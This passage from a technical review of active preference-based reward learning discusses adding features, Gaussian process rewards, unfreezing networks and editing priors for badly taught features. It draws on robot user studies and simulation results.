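If one question in ten is random, five of 50 labels go to questions that are usually less informative. The learner can use the random questions as test pairs and can reweight its answers towards the natural mix of questions. Five pairs are too few to do either well, so more of the questions need to be random when a serious misfit is likely. Even then, the learner can at best reach the same weights as random querying.

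### Adding features

A new feature can remove the misfit itself. In Tien and colleagues' itch-scratching task, a successful scratch requires the robot to touch the right spot, move far enough from its previous point of contact and not press too hard. The network's inputs included all the measurements needed to learn this, but it failed to do so with 52,326 labels, with more hidden units or with irrelevant inputs removed. Performance rose sharply when the researchers added an input recording whether the robot had just scratched successfully.

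This required no extra preference labels, but someone had to know which feature was missing and write a program to detect it. The same experiment suggests that such a feature is hard to learn from comparisons alone, at least for this network and these trajectories.

Adding every feature that might matter can also make the reward model worse. In the reaching task, performance fell steadily as the researchers left more irrelevant inputs in the reward model, because some of them happened to correlate with success in the training data. A linear head has the same risk. Each extra feature adds a weight to estimate from the labels, and no query rule can distinguish two features that always vary together in the pool.

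### A Gaussian process in place of the weighted sum

If the right features are present but the reward is not linear in them, the learner can keep the features and replace the weighted sum with a nonlinear function. In *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020) model the reward as an unknown smooth function of the features, using a Gaussian process in which options with similar features have similar rewards. They set the reward of one reference point to zero, because adding a constant to every reward does not change the comparisons, and update the distribution over reward functions with a Laplace approximation.

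The difference in reward between two options then has a mean m and a variance s², as it does with a Gaussian over w. The learner can therefore still choose queries by information gain, using a formula that needs no sampling.

The user study suits the method well. Ten people taught a robot arm to play a kind of mini-golf with eight targets, which each person had ranked with scores from 2 to 9. The only features were the speed and the angle of the shot. A linear reward is highest at an extreme speed and an extreme angle, so it can never favour a target in the middle. Each person answered 15 questions for each of three learners and five random test questions, then rated each learner's best shot out of 9:

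| Learner | Accuracy on test questions | Rating of best shot |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, information gain | 0.74 | 6.9 |
| Gaussian process, random queries | 0.62 | 5.1 |
| Linear reward, information gain | 0.62 | 3.4 |

The active Gaussian process was significantly better than both alternatives on both measures. The other two were equally accurate, but people rated the randomly queried Gaussian process higher on average. For this task, a suitable model seems to have mattered more to the robot's behaviour than choosing the questions actively. The accuracy figures are rough because they rest on 50 test answers in total.

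In simulated driving (four features) and tossing (two features), the Gaussian process also did better than the linear model when the true reward was quadratic. When the true reward was linear, the linear model learned faster, but the Gaussian process caught up within 200 queries. Most of the recorded trajectories were uneventful, and Bıyık and colleagues warn that a test set full of them could make random querying look as good as active querying, or better. They therefore tested on a deliberately varied set of pairs.

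The Gaussian process needs more queries as the number of features grows. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2023), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization*, added an experiment on a swimming robot with ten features. When the true reward was linear, the Gaussian process was still improving after 200 queries but remained behind the linear model. The researchers assume throughout that the number of features is small, so these results offer little support for using the method on thousands of language-model features.

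A Gaussian process also cannot make up for a missing feature, because it still gives the same reward to two options with the same features. It would learn the passenger's preferred speed, but not a preference about something the program never measured.

### Unfreezing the network

When a network supplies the features, the learner can update the network instead of keeping it frozen. This may recover information that is in the input but missing from the frozen features, but not information that never reached the network, such as the hidden food in the feeding task.

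It is hard to keep a useful posterior while the features change. The subspace filter of Zhou and Biyik does this by writing the network's parameters as θ = θ* + Au, where θ* is a starting point, the columns of A are the directions in which the parameters can move, and u is a short vector to be learned. Because A stays fixed during querying, more answers will not add the missing feature if none of these directions produces it.

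Their experiments compare ways of representing uncertainty in a trainable network, so they don't measure how much unfreezing features helps when the frozen ones are inadequate. The closest evidence from language models is the advantage *RewardUQ* found in adjusting a general-purpose model with at least 62,000 comparisons. For robots, according to Bıyık and colleagues' 2023 paper, neural-network rewards usually need tens of thousands of queries. Zhou and Biyik's filter needs far fewer on its benchmark tasks, though choosing the queries actively did not clearly help.

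### Features the learner has but does not understand

A robot can also have the right feature but a badly wrong estimate of its weight, a problem that *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) addresses. For example, a person demonstrating how to carry a mug of coffee may keep it away from a laptop but forget to keep it away from people. The demonstrations then wrongly suggest that distance to people does not matter, and a learner that uses them as its prior must use its first queries to correct the mistake.

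An earlier method by the same group sorts the features into those that the demonstrations taught well, those they taught badly and those irrelevant to the task. Merker and colleagues edit the prior to match:

- For well-taught features, it keeps the mean and covariance from the demonstrations.
- For badly taught features, it becomes flat, so the queries alone determine the weights.
- For irrelevant features, it concentrates near zero.

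Most of the uncertainty is now about the badly taught features, so the unchanged information gain rule picks queries about them. The robot can also tell the person which features are still uncertain and ask them to concentrate on those.

In two simulated tasks, each with four relevant and four irrelevant features, the robot earned 13.0% more reward with the edited prior than with the standard method after five queries, and 11.3% more after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four queries in one configuration. In a study with 12 people and ten queries per task, the edited prior and the explanations each significantly improved the learned reward, and they worked better together. The researchers gave the robot the correct sorting of the features, so they did not test the effect of a wrong sorting on these results. In simulation, when the robot mistook a well-taught feature for a badly taught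 one, the feature lost its useful prior and the robot did worse at the start.

The explanations helped most in the first few queries. In simulations with one badly taught feature, performance peaked early and then declined, because the answers gave no information about how to balance that feature against the others.

All of this assumes the list of candidate features is sufficient. The method resolves ambiguity about known features, but it can't flatten the prior for a feature that isn't on the list. The explanations could make a missing feature harder to find. A person who follows the instruction to judge only the distance to people will ignore anything else they dislike about the two paths, so their answers will fit the model better than their preferences do.
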